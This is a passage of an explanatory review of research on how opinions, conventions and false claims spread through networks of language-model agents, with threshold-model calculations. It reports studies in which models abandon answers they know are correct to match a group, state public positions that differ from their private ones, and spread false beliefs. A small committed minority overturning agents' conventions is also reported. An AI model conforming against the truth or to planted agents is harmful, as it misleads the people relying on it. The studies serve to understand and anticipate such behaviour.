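Starting from $q=0$ and recalculating the right-hand side until it stops changing gives $q$. A similar average over all $k$ contacts gives the final proportion of agents that have shared. If every agent has three contacts and responds as in the example, and 5% of agents start, $q$ settles at just over 6% and about 7% of the population has shared by the end of the cascade. The calculation assumes a network with few triangles.

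Baumann and Starnini tested these predictions against simulations in which 1,000 agents each queried the language model at every decision. They used two random networks, averaging two and five contacts per agent, and a third network with a few well-connected hubs. They ran 100 cascades for each combination of post, network and initial share of sharers. The predictions closely matched the simulations throughout, including the point at which cascades went from small to global. On the sparsest network, the number in Watts's cascade condition was 0.79 for the gun post and at most 0.33 for the others. The gun post was also the only one whose sharing jumped on that network, from 1.6% of agents at the start to about 73% at the end.

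The close match is unsurprising because the simulated agents saw only the post, the number of contacts and the number of sharers, which were exactly the things the measurement had covered. Baumann and Starnini say they expected agreement. Even so, the post about the police, and to a lesser extent the one about limiting migration, spread slightly earlier than predicted. The more useful result is how far the predictions go wrong when the measurement leaves something out.

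### The cost of ignoring degree

To see what happens without information about degree (an agent's number of contacts), Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured responses over all the degrees that occur in a network, counting each degree once, and gave every agent the average. In the network with hubs, 71% of agents have three to five contacts. Only 11% have ten or more, but these agents have so many different degrees that they account for 94% of the average. The average is therefore close to the response of a hub, which responds to a much smaller share of its contacts than an agent with few contacts does.

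With this response, 1% of agents or fewer were enough to start a global cascade on that network, whereas the measured responses require 4% to 13%. Over the range of initial shares tested, the predicted final cascade size was wrong by 17 to 38 percentage points on average, depending on the post. Weighting the average toward common degrees, or toward degrees that cascades often reach, reduced the average error over all posts and networks from 14 points to 9 or 8.

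They also tried giving every agent the response measured in one large group, where an agent had 155 contacts. If the response depends on the share of contacts who are sharing, one out of three has the same effect as about 52 out of 155, and a starting group of 0.5% sets off a global cascade on every network. If it depends on the number of contacts who are sharing, an agent with five contacts can never reach the dozen or so it needs, and almost nothing spreads.

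No simple correction removes the error from ignoring degree, the number of contacts an agent has. Ignoring degree usually made a post appear to spread too easily, but on the sparsest network it made the gun post appear to spread less easily than it did, and a cascade that reached most of the population was missed. The average is exact when every agent has the same degree, and its error generally grows as degrees become more unequal. Even on the same network, the error could differ by a factor of about two between posts for which agents' responses depended on degree to a similar extent.

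### What moves the threshold

Posts about migration or guns may touch on opinions a model has picked up in training. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) chose claims with little moral content that no model could look up, such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston". They told each agent how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim, and the agent answered ADOPT or DECLINE. The main model was Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, and they used a Mistral model with 7 billion as a check. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's internal scores instead of repeating each question.

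The chance of adoption rose in an S-shape with the number of peers who accepted the claim. They defined the threshold as the number of peers at which that chance reaches one half, and three things moved it:

- **Plausibility.** The Mistral model needed about 2 peers to accept a forecast of 22°C, 5 for 35°C and 10 for 45°C.
- **Source.** Qwen accepted a plausible forecast from 3 peers described as professional meteorologists, but needed more than 9 if they were people known for spreading rumours.
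- **Persona.** An agent described as trusting and highly attuned to others adopted the claim after hearing from one peer. Agents described as sceptical or independent never adopted it, even when all ten peers had.

Background information had a similar effect. An agent told that Boston was having a heat wave or a cold snap needed more peers before it accepted 22°C. Banerjee and Moghaddas propose that all these influences act through a single quantity, how well a claim fits what the model already believes. As evidence, they show that adding the separate effects of claim, source and persona accounts for 92% of the variation in Qwen's thresholds and 80% in Mistral's. But several unrelated influences could add up just as well, and the study measured only behaviour, not what happens inside the model.

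The S-shape may also arise partly because the model is following instructions. The standard prompt describes the agent as weighing what its peers think and tending to accept a claim once enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false. That is close to a definition of a threshold. Baumann and Starnini's prompt had no such instruction and still produced responses that mostly rose with the number of sharers, which suggests that the instruction isn't the whole explanation.

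Peers can also lead an agent to give a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly alone. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, gave models simple visual tasks, such as choosing which of two lines matched a third in length. The models answered correctly when alone, but they became more likely to give the wrong answer as more supposed participants gave it. Some went along with the group almost every time. The models conformed more on harder tasks.

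Conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the participants dissented by giving the right answer, and it almost disappeared when half did. Most models also conformed more when answering publicly than privately, so the position an AI agent takes publicly can differ from its preference, as with Matza's delinquents.

Bellina and colleagues found that models conformed more to peers described as scientists or judges, and less to those described as children or chatbots. Many experiments call the other agents "peers" or "friends". If agents in a real population know that the others are AI, they may influence each other less than those experiments imply.

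### Adopting a claim and keeping it

Banerjee and Moghaddas also placed 30 agents on networks and let them influence each other. When a claim was moderately plausible, nearly all agents adopted it in some runs and hardly any did in others, even under identical conditions. They used one such claim, a forecast of 36°C, to compare two kinds of network in which agents had six contacts on average. Over 100 runs of each, an average of 67% of agents adopted the claim on a clustered ring and 43% on a random network. With the Mistral model and a suitable claim, the averages were 83% and 65%.

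This is the advantage of clustering that Centola and Macy found for strict thresholds. Banerjee and Moghaddas point out that their agents fall in the narrow region where it should appear, because they almost never adopt without reinforcement and almost always adopt with it. The gun post in Baumann and Starnini's study would fall outside that region for agents with few contacts. The populations were also small. With 30 agents and six contacts each, even a random network contains many triangles, and its long ties don't span much distance.

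The simulation also left each agent's degree, its number of contacts, out of the prompt. It converted the share of contacts that had adopted into a number out of ten, and the prompt referred to "your 10 peers". An agent with three adopters among six contacts and one with ten among 20 were both told that five of their ten peers had adopted. This builds a fractional threshold into the population, so the simulation could not have revealed the effect of degree that Baumann and Starnini measured.

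Banerjee and Moghaddas also measured separately how agents give up a claim. Agents that had already adopted it received a different prompt, which stated that they currently believed the claim and how many peers still did, and asked whether to MAINTAIN or ABANDON it. The researchers then gradually raised the share of committed agents from zero to 40% and lowered it again. Once the population had reached agreement, it still agreed after every committed agent was gone. This asymmetry was strongest for implausible claims, which took many committed agents to establish but were almost as stable as plausible ones afterwards.

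This is the same hysteresis that Thurner and colleagues' model predicts for divided societies, but here it follows from the agents' measured responses. When everyone believes a claim, each agent is told that all ten of its peers still believe it, and it almost never abandons the claim. Part of the difference between adopting and abandoning a claim may come from the prompt's wording, which described the remaining peers as not having weighed in before adoption and as having dropped the claim afterwards. The simulations were also short, at 20 steps per level of pressure, and included no competing claim that agents could adopt instead.

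### Following the majority

Agents behave a little differently when they choose between two competing options. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families in groups. The options were arbitrary letters, and half of the agents in a group started with each. At each step, one random agent received a list of all the other agents' current choices and picked an option. The prompt didn't tell the agent to follow the majority or reveal its own earlier choice.

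If $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers holding each option in a group of $N$, let $s=(N_A-N_B)/N$. It runs from $-1$, when everyone holds B, to 1, when everyone holds A. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the chance of choosing A was close to

$$P(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[1+\tanh(\beta s)\bigr].$$

Spins in a simple model of a magnet line up with one another by this rule. $\beta$ is called the "majority force". If 60% of the group holds A, then $s=0.2$, and an agent picks A about 60% of the time when $\beta=1$, 69% when $\beta=2$ and 82% when $\beta=3.75$. A small majority therefore grows only if $\beta$ is above 1. Near an even split, $\beta=1$ is equivalent to copying a random member of the group, as in the voter model.

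In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, $\beta$ also fell as the group grew. Poor counting doesn't explain these results. When De Marzo and colleagues asked the same models which letter was more common in a list, even the models that barely followed a majority did well, and they did not do much worse on longer lists.

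Larger groups also need a stronger majority force to become unanimous quickly. If everyone holds A and $\beta=2$, an agent that is asked again still picks B about 2% of the time. A group of 50 therefore has about one dissenter at any moment, and will soon have a moment with none. A group of 1,000 has about 20, who will practically never all disappear at once. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that quick unanimity requires $\beta$ to be above about $\frac12\ln N$, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The time to agree grows with the logarithm of the group size above this value and exponentially below it.

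Each model therefore has a critical group size, beyond which its agents fail to agree in a reasonable time. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. The published version of the study, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, concludes that the critical size rises quickly with a model's capabilities. However, all ten models are now at least two years old.

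Groups above the limit can split into two factions, as AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (2026) describes, but they can also fail to agree while nearly all members hold the same position. In the example with $\beta=2$, about 98% of a group of 1,000 hold the same position at any time, and the dissenters keep changing. In a threshold model, that would count as a position sweeping the population. An even, lasting mixture appears only when $\beta$ is below 1.

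Agents' choices also depend on what the options are called. When De Marzo and colleagues used "yes" and "no" instead of arbitrary letters, models preferred "yes" so strongly that randomly swapping the labels could not cancel the bias. Real disputes are rarely between arbitrary letters, and *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a follow-up in which De Marzo and others tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions about matters such as the environment and social justice. An agent's choice reflected both the majority opinion and the model's own bias. The wording of the prompt can matter even when the options are arbitrary. With two of five versions of the prompt, Llama 3 70B responded very differently and no longer fitted the formula.

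### Does size make agents easier or harder to sway?

Baumann and Starnini think their result agrees with De Marzo and colleagues' finding that the majority force weakens in larger groups. The two results are compatible up to a point, because a weaker majority force makes a minority more persuasive. When 20% of a group holds A, an agent picks A about 3% of the time if the majority force $\beta$ is 3, and 14% of the time if it is 1.5. In both studies, then, 20 supporters out of 100 can have more effect than two out of ten.

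But in De Marzo and colleagues' formula, an agent never becomes more likely than not to pick A until a majority holds it, whatever the size of the group. Baumann and Starnini's agents passed that point at around 10% when they had 152 contacts. The difference probably comes from what agents know about the peers who don't hold a position:

| Study | What the prompt conveys about the other peers | Can an agent go back? | Effect of more peers in total |
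|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and Starnini | Only that they are not among the supporters | No | A smaller share is enough |
| Banerjee and Moghaddas | They have not weighed in, or have dropped the claim | Only in the test of persistence | Not tested, always shown as ten |
| De Marzo and colleagues | They hold the rival option | Yes | The majority has a weaker pull |

The third arrangement is the most realistic when two positions are incompatible. A purchasing assistant whose other partners all insist on the old contract format faces more resistance than one whose other partners have not chosen yet. The low thresholds of well-connected agents in Baumann and Starnini's study may therefore not apply to a dispute in which both sides are visible. Predicting the behavior of such a population would require measuring agents' responses at every degree with both positions in the prompt, which nobody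 has done yet.

### Are AI agents easier to persuade than people?

One direct comparison suggests that AI agents need less social reinforcement than people do before they support a new policy or adopt a new technology. Researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash the demographic details and political orientation of participants in an earlier study, and the agents had lower thresholds than those participants in both cases. In simulations, new ideas spread further as AI agents made up more of the population, as one would expect if more of the population acts on the example of a few contacts.

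In visual tasks, people's conformity usually levels off once three or four others have given the wrong answer, with errors in 30% to 40% of cases. Bellina and colleagues found that a few large AI models levelled off at a similar point in such tasks, but most kept conforming more as the group grew to ten.

Still, low thresholds can't be assumed to be a general property of AI agents. Banerjee and Moghaddas's study used a single small model, and its personas covered the whole range, from following one peer to never following. Whoever writes the prompt chooses the persona. The comparison with people also depends on what the choice involves. In the coupon study, even people with two adopting friends rarely followed them, but redeeming a coupon requires a person to do something, whereas an AI agent that answers YES in an experiment bears no consequences.

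### Responses measured with fixed ties

In all these experiments, agents had no way to end a relation, and no prompt mentioned that a disagreement might end one. The closest thing to severance is a simulation by De Marzo and colleagues, in which 150 agents running Llama 3 70B updated their choices about ten times each. The researchers then split any group that hadn't become unanimous according to the option each agent held, and repeated the process until every group had stayed together twice in a row. The original group broke into progressively smaller ones, which could agree more easily. The programme imposed the splits, and every group then started afresh with a new decision, so the agents never had to choose between their position and their partners.

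The measured responses can still be informative about a population that loses ties. If an agent has no memory and sees only how many contacts it has and how many hold a position, it must respond to a lost contact as if that contact had never existed. The same assumption is doubtful for people. When a contact who holds the position leaves, the agent's response changes from $f(m,k)$ to $f(m-1,k-1)$.

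Losing ties without replacing them can then make agents harder to convert, even when the mix of positions around them stays the same. A fractional threshold would miss this effect. Suppose an agent has 50 contacts and 10 of them have shared a post. For at least one of Baumann and Starnini's four posts, that 20% is enough to make the agent more likely than not to share it. If the agent's circle shrinks to 20 contacts and four of them have shared the post, the fraction is still 20%, but it is now below the threshold for all four posts. Rewiring would not have this effect on an agent that replaces every lost contact, because its number of contacts stays the same.

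## Do AI populations on fixed networks agree or split?

In most simulations published in 2026, AI agents that kept the same contacts ended up largely in agreement. They stayed divided mainly when they regarded some contacts as opponents, or when they had long memories and their network was small and clustered. Researchers disagree about how much the network matters, partly because they measure different outcomes.

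### Friendly and unfriendly contacts

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated 9,600 groups of 32 agents. Each group discussed one question with two possible answers, either a competition maths problem or a political statement such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". On political statements, each agent spoke for a different person, described in a short profile. On maths problems, each agent had seen a different worked example.

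Each tie was either friendly or unfriendly and stayed the same throughout. In each of eight rounds, agents read their contacts' latest messages, chose an answer and wrote two sentences in its favour. The prompt listed messages from friendly contacts as coming from sources the agent tends to agree with, and those from unfriendly contacts as coming from sources it tends to disagree with. Agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

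El and colleagues asked each agent for its answer five times per round and treated consistent answers as a sign of conviction. They describe three regimes: indifference, where most agents answer inconsistently; consensus, where most answer consistently and mostly on the same side; and polarisation, where most answer consistently but are divided. Groups mostly began in indifference. Conviction then rose with all four language models tested, and the share of groups in consensus grew steadily.

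These labels are relative, so they can't show how often real camps formed. For each model and type of question, the third of observations with the least conviction are labelled indifference, and the median size of the majority divides the rest into polarisation and consensus. With Llama-3.1-8B on political statements, that median was 98%, so a group with 97% of its votes on one side could count as polarised. With GPT-4o-mini it was 69%, so half of the groups with strong opinions were split 69 to 31 or more evenly.

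### A threshold with some give

El and colleagues explain these outcomes with a rule based on the Ising model of a magnet. An agent's next position depends on its own lean, on pressure from its contacts and on chance. Let $F$ be the number of friendly contacts that hold position 1 minus the number that hold 0, and let $U$ be the same difference for unfriendly contacts. If $g$ is the agent's own lean towards position 1, the probability that it takes that position is

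$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_F F+w_U U+g)}}.$$

The weights $w_F$ and $w_U$ measure how strongly each kind of contact influences the agent. The agent moves towards the contact's position if the weight is positive and away from it if the weight is negative.

For an agent with only friendly contacts, this is a soft threshold, like the S-shaped curve that Macy and Evtushenko used in Granovetter's crowd model. Suppose the agent has four friendly contacts, $w_F$ is 2, and it leans against position 1 with $g=-2$. If two contacts hold position 1, then $F=0$ and the agent takes that position 12% of the time. If three do, then $F=2$ and the probability is 88%. The agent therefore usually behaves like one with a strict threshold of three contacts.

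More generally, an agent with $k$ friendly contacts becomes more likely than not to take position 1 once the number that hold it exceeds

$$\frac{k}{2}-\frac{g}{2w_F}.$$

An agent with no lean follows the majority. A lean raises or lowers the threshold by a fixed number of contacts, half a contact in the example. Raising it by that much puts the threshold at 62.5% for an agent with four contacts but only 52.5% for one with 20, so agents with many contacts follow the majority more closely whatever their lean.

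When El and colleagues fitted the rule to their agents, friendly contacts had weights between 0.99 and 3.03, depending on the model and the type of question. Unfriendly contacts never had a weight above 0.73. Most of their weights were still positive, so agents moved slightly towards contacts with whom, according to the prompt, they tend to disagree. El and colleagues conclude that unfriendly ties are too weak to keep two camps apart, which favours consensus.

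The models differ in a way that supports this explanation. On political statements, groups were more divided the less their agents followed unfriendly contacts:

| Model | Weight of a friendly contact | Weight of an unfriendly contact | Median majority in groups with strong opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.00 | −0.47 | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.76 | −0.01 | 80% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.99 | 0.20 | 86% |
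| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.34 | 0.32 | 98% |

The maths problems show the same pattern, from a median majority of 74% with GPT-4o-mini to over 99% with Gemma. But four models are too few to establish the cause. Besides hostility, strong and opposed leans can keep agents polarised under the same rule, as El and colleagues note. Their experiment probably understates this effect, because they kept only the questions on which agents' answers varied most before discussion.

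Friendly ties alone can also preserve two camps if the network contains cohesive groups. In the earlier example of two groups of five joined by a single tie, suppose that the groups hold opposite positions, every tie is friendly with a weight of 2, and no agent has a lean. An agent at either end of the joining tie has four contacts on its own side and one on the other, so it keeps its position with a probability of 99.8% per round. If it switches, its contacts will almost certainly bring it back in the next round. The 9,600 groups were on random networks and lattices, which don't have separate communities of this kind, so they don't test the case in which threshold models most clearly predict camps.

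### Agreeing on a word

Many disputes between AI agents will be about coordination, where agreeing on a position matters more than which position wins. The purchasing assistants with two contract formats are an example. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied such choices in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form.

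In each step of the game, two random agents meet and each picks one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five meetings and are not instructed to make the whole population agree. To simulate large populations, Flint and colleagues measured how likely a language model was to pick each word for each of the 1,365 possible memories. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities. The researchers did this for four models and eleven pairs of words.

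Populations nearly always agreed, and the word they chose was more predictable in larger ones. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time. The share rose to 72% in groups of ten and 98% in groups of 100, and practically every group of 1,000 chose it. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

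The explanation resembles the tipping points of threshold models. All agents start with empty memories and the same probabilities, so every large population begins with nearly the same mix of choices and moves in the same direction. In a group of three, a few early coincidences can push the mix past the tipping point, toward the other word. Groups don't always settle on the word that agents prefer individually. With one pair of words, Llama agents preferred one when asked alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

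De Marzo and colleagues found the opposite effect of size, in that their groups stopped reaching agreement once they became too large. Their agents saw everyone's choices at once, while agents in the naming game learn only from the partners they meet. De Marzo and colleagues also required unanimity, whereas Flint and colleagues counted a population as agreed once 98% of recent meetings produced a match, which leaves room for a few dissenters.

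The main exceptions were large Llama populations choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", which kept using both words. For "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, so a population that comes close to it drifts away again. Any agent could meet any other and none belonged to a side, so these populations had not split into camps.

### What a sparse network changes

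In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same measured probabilities to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents on four kinds of network. In the first, any agent could meet any other. In the second, each agent had four random contacts. In the other two, the number of ties varied between agents, and one of these had hubs with up to 100 ties in a population of 10,000.

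Agreement usually took longer on sparser networks. With QwQ-32B and four contacts per agent, it took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as when everyone could meet everyone, depending on the pair of words. The delay mostly disappeared as agents gained contacts, and with 16 each, no pair took more than 1.8 times as long. GPT-4o and Phi-4 showed the same trend, but Llama did not, and for some pairs its agents agreed fastest on the sparse network.

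The network rarely changed which word won. Of the 44 combinations of model and words, 42 led to agreement in every run on every network, and in 40 of these the same word won most runs on each network. In the other two, both with GPT-4o, the usual winner depended on the network. In populations of 10,000 where everyone could meet everyone, GPT-4o agents always chose "she" over "he", but with four contacts each they chose "he" in 95% of runs.

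Sparse ties can also produce agreement. Llama populations of 1,000 or more never agreed on "young" or "old" when every agent could meet every other, but they agreed in every run when each agent had four fixed contacts. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' model, lasting mixtures were also less common on sparse networks. Passaro and colleagues then repeated the Llama runs with the same number of ties per agent but new random partners before every meeting. The populations again failed to agree on "young" or "old", so agreement depended on agents meeting the same contacts repeatedly.

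For most other words, fixed contacts slowed agreement. When partners changed constantly, populations typically agreed 14% sooner, and the ten slowest cases agreed 45% sooner. Passaro and colleagues think that neighbours who keep meeting maintain local agreements that conflict with the rest of the population. On random networks, these local agreements eventually give way because no part is isolated enough for them to last.

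### Small clusters and long memories

Local agreements can last when the network has clusters. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran the naming game 432 times on eight networks of 16 agents. Each agent had three fixed contacts and chose among ten letters. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and remembered their last two, five or ten meetings. Four of the networks were decentralised, with short paths and little clustering. The other four had longer paths and were more centralised or more tightly clustered.

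In the typical run, the number of letters in use fell quickly, to three or fewer within about 200 meetings, but only a minority of runs had a single letter left after 400 meetings. More letters remained in use in the clustered networks than in the decentralised ones, and in both kinds more remained when agents had longer memories.

Pairs of agents could usually succeed without the whole group agreeing. In the clustered networks, 89% to 94% of late meetings produced a match. Each network has 24 ties, so if two camps used different letters and only two ties joined them, 22 of every 24 meetings, or 92%, would still succeed on average. A company that monitored only the success of its agents' transactions could therefore overlook a split. The split would be visible among the agents that connect the clusters, which did have lower success than other agents in the same network.

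The length of agents' memory affected how soon a group settled, which is when the number of letters in use stopped falling. Increasing memory from two meetings to ten raised the time to settle from 419 to 615 meetings in the decentralised networks, but cut it from 926 to 190 in the clustered ones. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert argue that agents with long memories quickly lock in their own cluster's letter, and that different clusters lock in different letters.

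A simple calculation shows why memory would protect a cluster. Suppose an agent has two contacts in its own cluster and one in another cluster that uses a different letter. It picks the letter its partners used more often in the meetings it remembers, or chooses at random if both were used equally. With a memory of two meetings, it picks the other cluster's letter 33% of the time, the same as if it copied a random contact in a voter model. With a memory of five this falls to 21%, and with ten to about 14%. Longer memory therefore makes the agent behave more like one with a threshold of one half. Because two of its three ties are within its own cluster, this makes the cluster harder to convert.

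The measured choices are consistent with this. A rule in which agents respond to their partners' recent choices fit the data better than one in which agents repeat whatever has earned them points. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 of the same histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, those models picked the same letter as Gemini about 95% of the time. However, the groups were tiny, and a letter counted as surviving did not necessarily have its own cluster.

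### Does the network matter at all?

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, studied beliefs and reached a very different conclusion. The agents stated how confident they were that a claim was true, heard another agent's estimate and gave a new one. The claims included facts, common myths and open questions. Dhayalkar measured 73,080 such updates with eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, then used the results to simulate networks of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. In each round, every agent heard from one random contact.

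Neither the average number of ties nor a standard measure of how well the network holds together explained any of the variation in the population's final average belief. In real groups of 12 agents, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. With four of the eight models, populations came to believe false claims, such as that humans use only 10% of their brains.

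The network has little effect on the final average because agents that share a model tend to drift in the same direction. With the smallest model, a typical exchange raised the two agents' average belief in a false claim by about 25 percentage points. At that rate, even groups with no ties between them will end up believing the same thing, so their agreement would not be evidence that the belief had spread across the network.

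Dhayalkar also found that agents sometimes moved away from the peer they heard, as when an agent at 50% hears an estimate of 80% and then answers 45%. Among agents whose estimates differed by at least 30 points, this happened in 5% to 24% of updates, depending on the model. Neither this nor the opposition between parties in Nettasinghe and colleagues' model fits an ordinary threshold model.

These agents may not have been reacting against the peer, though, because models also changed their estimates when the prompt only asked them to reconsider. An agent that was going to raise its estimate anyway would count as moving away if it heard a lower one. Dhayalkar corrected for this drift in a related measure, the share of updates that ended outside the range between the two estimates. Depending on the model, that share was 22% to 68% before the correction and 4% to 38% after it. The figures for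 movement away from a peer don't include this correction, so they probably overstate repulsion.

Dhayalkar mostly agrees with Passaro and colleagues about where a population ends up. The same word won on every network in 40 of 42 combinations, which also suggests that the model matters more than the network. They differ on other outcomes. Passaro and colleagues measured how long agreement took, which Dhayalkar's comparison of final averages leaves out. An average can also be the same whether everyone is 50% sure or the population is split into two opposed halves.

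The task probably explains much of the remaining difference. A factual claim gives every agent a reason, or at least a bias, to move in a certain direction even without influence from others. In the naming game either word works, so agents can agree only through their contacts, and the network limits how fast they do so.

Differences between models matter too, but they can't be the whole explanation, because both Dhayalkar's experiments and those of El and colleagues included Llama-3.1-8B. With this model, El and colleagues' rule scored 82% when predicting agents' next positions on political statements from each agent's actual ties. A version that used only the whole group's average opinion scored 55%, on a scale where predicting that nobody ever changes scores 50%. Agents' next positions therefore depended heavily on their contacts, though part of the rule's advantage comes from the friendly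 and unfriendly labels, which the group average ignores. El and colleagues obtained similar accuracy with a mixed group of 64 agents running on the larger models GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

No comparison yet isolates the effect of the task. That would require running the same models on the same networks, once with a coordination problem and once with a claim. Some of the networks would also need separate communities. Passaro and colleagues' networks had none, and neither of Dhayalkar's two network measures describes communities directly.

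### How many committed agents overturn a convention?

Passaro and colleagues also tested how secure an established agreement is. They started with 10,000 agents who all used one word, replaced some with committed agents who always used the other, and looked for the smallest share that converted the population in at least half of the runs. That share depended heavily on where the committed agents were. On the network with hubs, its median was about 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest ties.

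These figures are much closer together if one counts ties instead of agents. Each meeting in these simulations takes place along a randomly chosen tie, so an agent with ten times as many ties takes part in ten times as many meetings. The last two columns below follow from the degrees that Passaro and colleagues report:

| Position of the committed agents | Median share of agents needed | Average number of ties each | Share of all tie ends |
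|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 54 | 16% |
| Random | 16% | 9 | 16% |
| Fewest ties | 35% | 4 | 17% |

The same calculation for their network with more even degrees gives about 13% for all three positions. The number of committed agents may therefore matter less than the share of meetings they take part in. This pattern is in the medians, and individual cases varied enormously. Some Llama populations gave up a word after meeting a handful of committed agents among 10,000, while in a few cases the word changed only when the whole population was replaced. The word that a population would have chosen for itself was usually harder to displace.

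For comparison, Passaro and colleagues cite 25% as the share needed to overturn a convention in experiments with human groups, and 2% to 67% in AI populations where everyone can meet everyone. Tests on such populations can make a convention look harder to overturn than it is. With Phi-4, overturning the preferred word took a median of 29% of agents when everyone could meet everyone, but 13% when each had four contacts. Llama was again an exception, at 24% and 31% respectively.

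Dhayalkar found that committed agents had a much weaker effect on beliefs. When up to 10% of the population held a fixed belief of 95% in a claim, the population's average belief moved by at most 15 percentage points. Agreement did become rarer, and with Qwen2.5-3B the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 91% to 17%, with no increase in polarisation. Dhayalkar concludes that committed agents scatter a population's beliefs instead of winning the population over.

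Part of that scattering may come from the definitions. A run counts as consensus if the standard deviation of beliefs is below 0.12. Suppose 10% of agents are committed and stay at 95%, while all the others agree exactly on 40%. The standard deviation is then 0.165, so the run isn't counted as consensus if the calculation includes the committed agents. It isn't counted as polarised either, because that requires more than 20% of agents at each end of the scale. But the definitions can't explain all of the scattering. With Llama, consensus fell from 100% of runs to none, including runs on a true claim, where its populations usually ended with a high belief, so the committed agents should have added little to the spread.

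The committed agents in the two studies also had very different opportunities to influence others. In Dhayalkar's 30 rounds, committed agents at 10% of the population would reach an ordinary agent about three times, and that agent gained nothing by agreeing. In the naming game, an agent loses points for every mismatch and keeps it in memory, and each agent that switches makes the new word more useful to the next. A committed minority is therefore a greater threat to a shared contract format than to a shared belief.

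Committed agents also kept all their ties in both studies, however often they disagreed with their contacts. If their influence depends on the share of meetings they take part in, cutting ties over disagreement could weaken them without changing anyone's mind. It could also leave them with a small camp of their own.

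## Do AI agents form camps when they choose their own ties?

AI agents that choose their own contacts tend to end up with like-minded ones, but they don't always form camps. In one simulation, a thousand agents divided into two groups that mostly talked among themselves. In another, agents stopped replying to opponents, but their ties hardly sorted by opinion. In a third, frequent changes of contacts weakened the original communities.

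### Choosing whom to talk to

The clearest case of camps comes from Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*. Each of their main simulations had 1,000 agents running on GPT-3.5 and discussing one political issue. The agents began on a ring, each with about four ties, nearly all to close neighbours. The researchers gave them random opinions on a five-point scale from left to right, with 40% neutral. Each round had three stages:

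1. **Self-expression.** The agent writes a short message giving reasons for its current opinion.
2. **Communication.** The agent sees a contact's opinion and reasons, and says whether it would enjoy continuing the conversation. If not, the program gives it a random new contact. The agent can then write a message to persuade its contact, or stay silent.
3. **Opinion update.** The agent reads the messages it has received and chooses one of the five opinions.

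Agents therefore choose which ties to end, but replacement contacts are random, and positions can change in any direction. Ties are also directed, because an agent chooses whom it writes to but updates its opinion based on what others write to it. An agent that drops a contact loses its influence on that contact, who can still write to the agent. In Min and San Miguel's cascade model, by contrast, an agent that cuts a tie to an adopter is no longer influenced by that adopter.

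By the end, the share of neutral agents had fallen from 40% to 22.5% on partisan alignment, 5.1% on banning abortion and 0.4% on gun control. Interactions between agents in the same camp rose by between 157% and 383%, and made up 48.5% to 88.3% of all interactions.

Part of that rise is not due to agents choosing their contacts. The figures imply that about 18% of interactions were within a camp at the start, which is what chance would produce with 30% of agents on each side and 40% neutral. If all the neutral agents took sides and the two camps were equal, chance would raise this share to 50%, an increase of about 178%, even if no agent changed contacts.

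The better evidence for sorting is that opponents rarely interacted. Only 7.4% to 10.2% of interactions were between the two camps, compared with the 50% expected from random contact between two equal camps with no neutral agents. The agents did form camps, but some contact between them continued.

### A lean that a self-check removed

The camps were uneven at first, with more agents on the left. To find out why, Piao and colleagues paired agents that already agreed and let one send the other a message. Right-leaning agents sometimes moved to the left after hearing from an agent on their own side, but left-leaning agents never moved to the right. Some agents also wrote messages that contradicted the opinion they were supposed to hold. This model bias appeared even when agents were paired only with others who shared their opinion.

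The researchers then made agents check whether their messages matched their opinions and whether each change of opinion was plausible. An agent that failed the check had to try again. Two camps still formed, but they were now about equal in size. Piao and colleagues conclude that the division comes from interaction and not from the model's political lean.

However, besides removing a bias, the self-check may make opinions harder to change. On average, over 60% of opinion updates failed it at least once, and an agent that kept failing skipped that stage, which presumably left its opinion unchanged. A population that starts evenly split is then more likely to stay that way. The result shows that two camps can form without a strong lean, but the balance between them could partly come from the even starting split.

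### The same agents without a choice of ties

Piao and colleagues also took away the agents' choice of contacts. In one version, agents kept their original contacts throughout, and in the other, they always talked to random ones. Neither version produced balanced camps, and one side ended up with about 75% of the agents.

Choosing contacts therefore seems to have protected the smaller side from conversion. This fits Durrett and colleagues' finding that a minority can survive when random agents replace dropped contacts.

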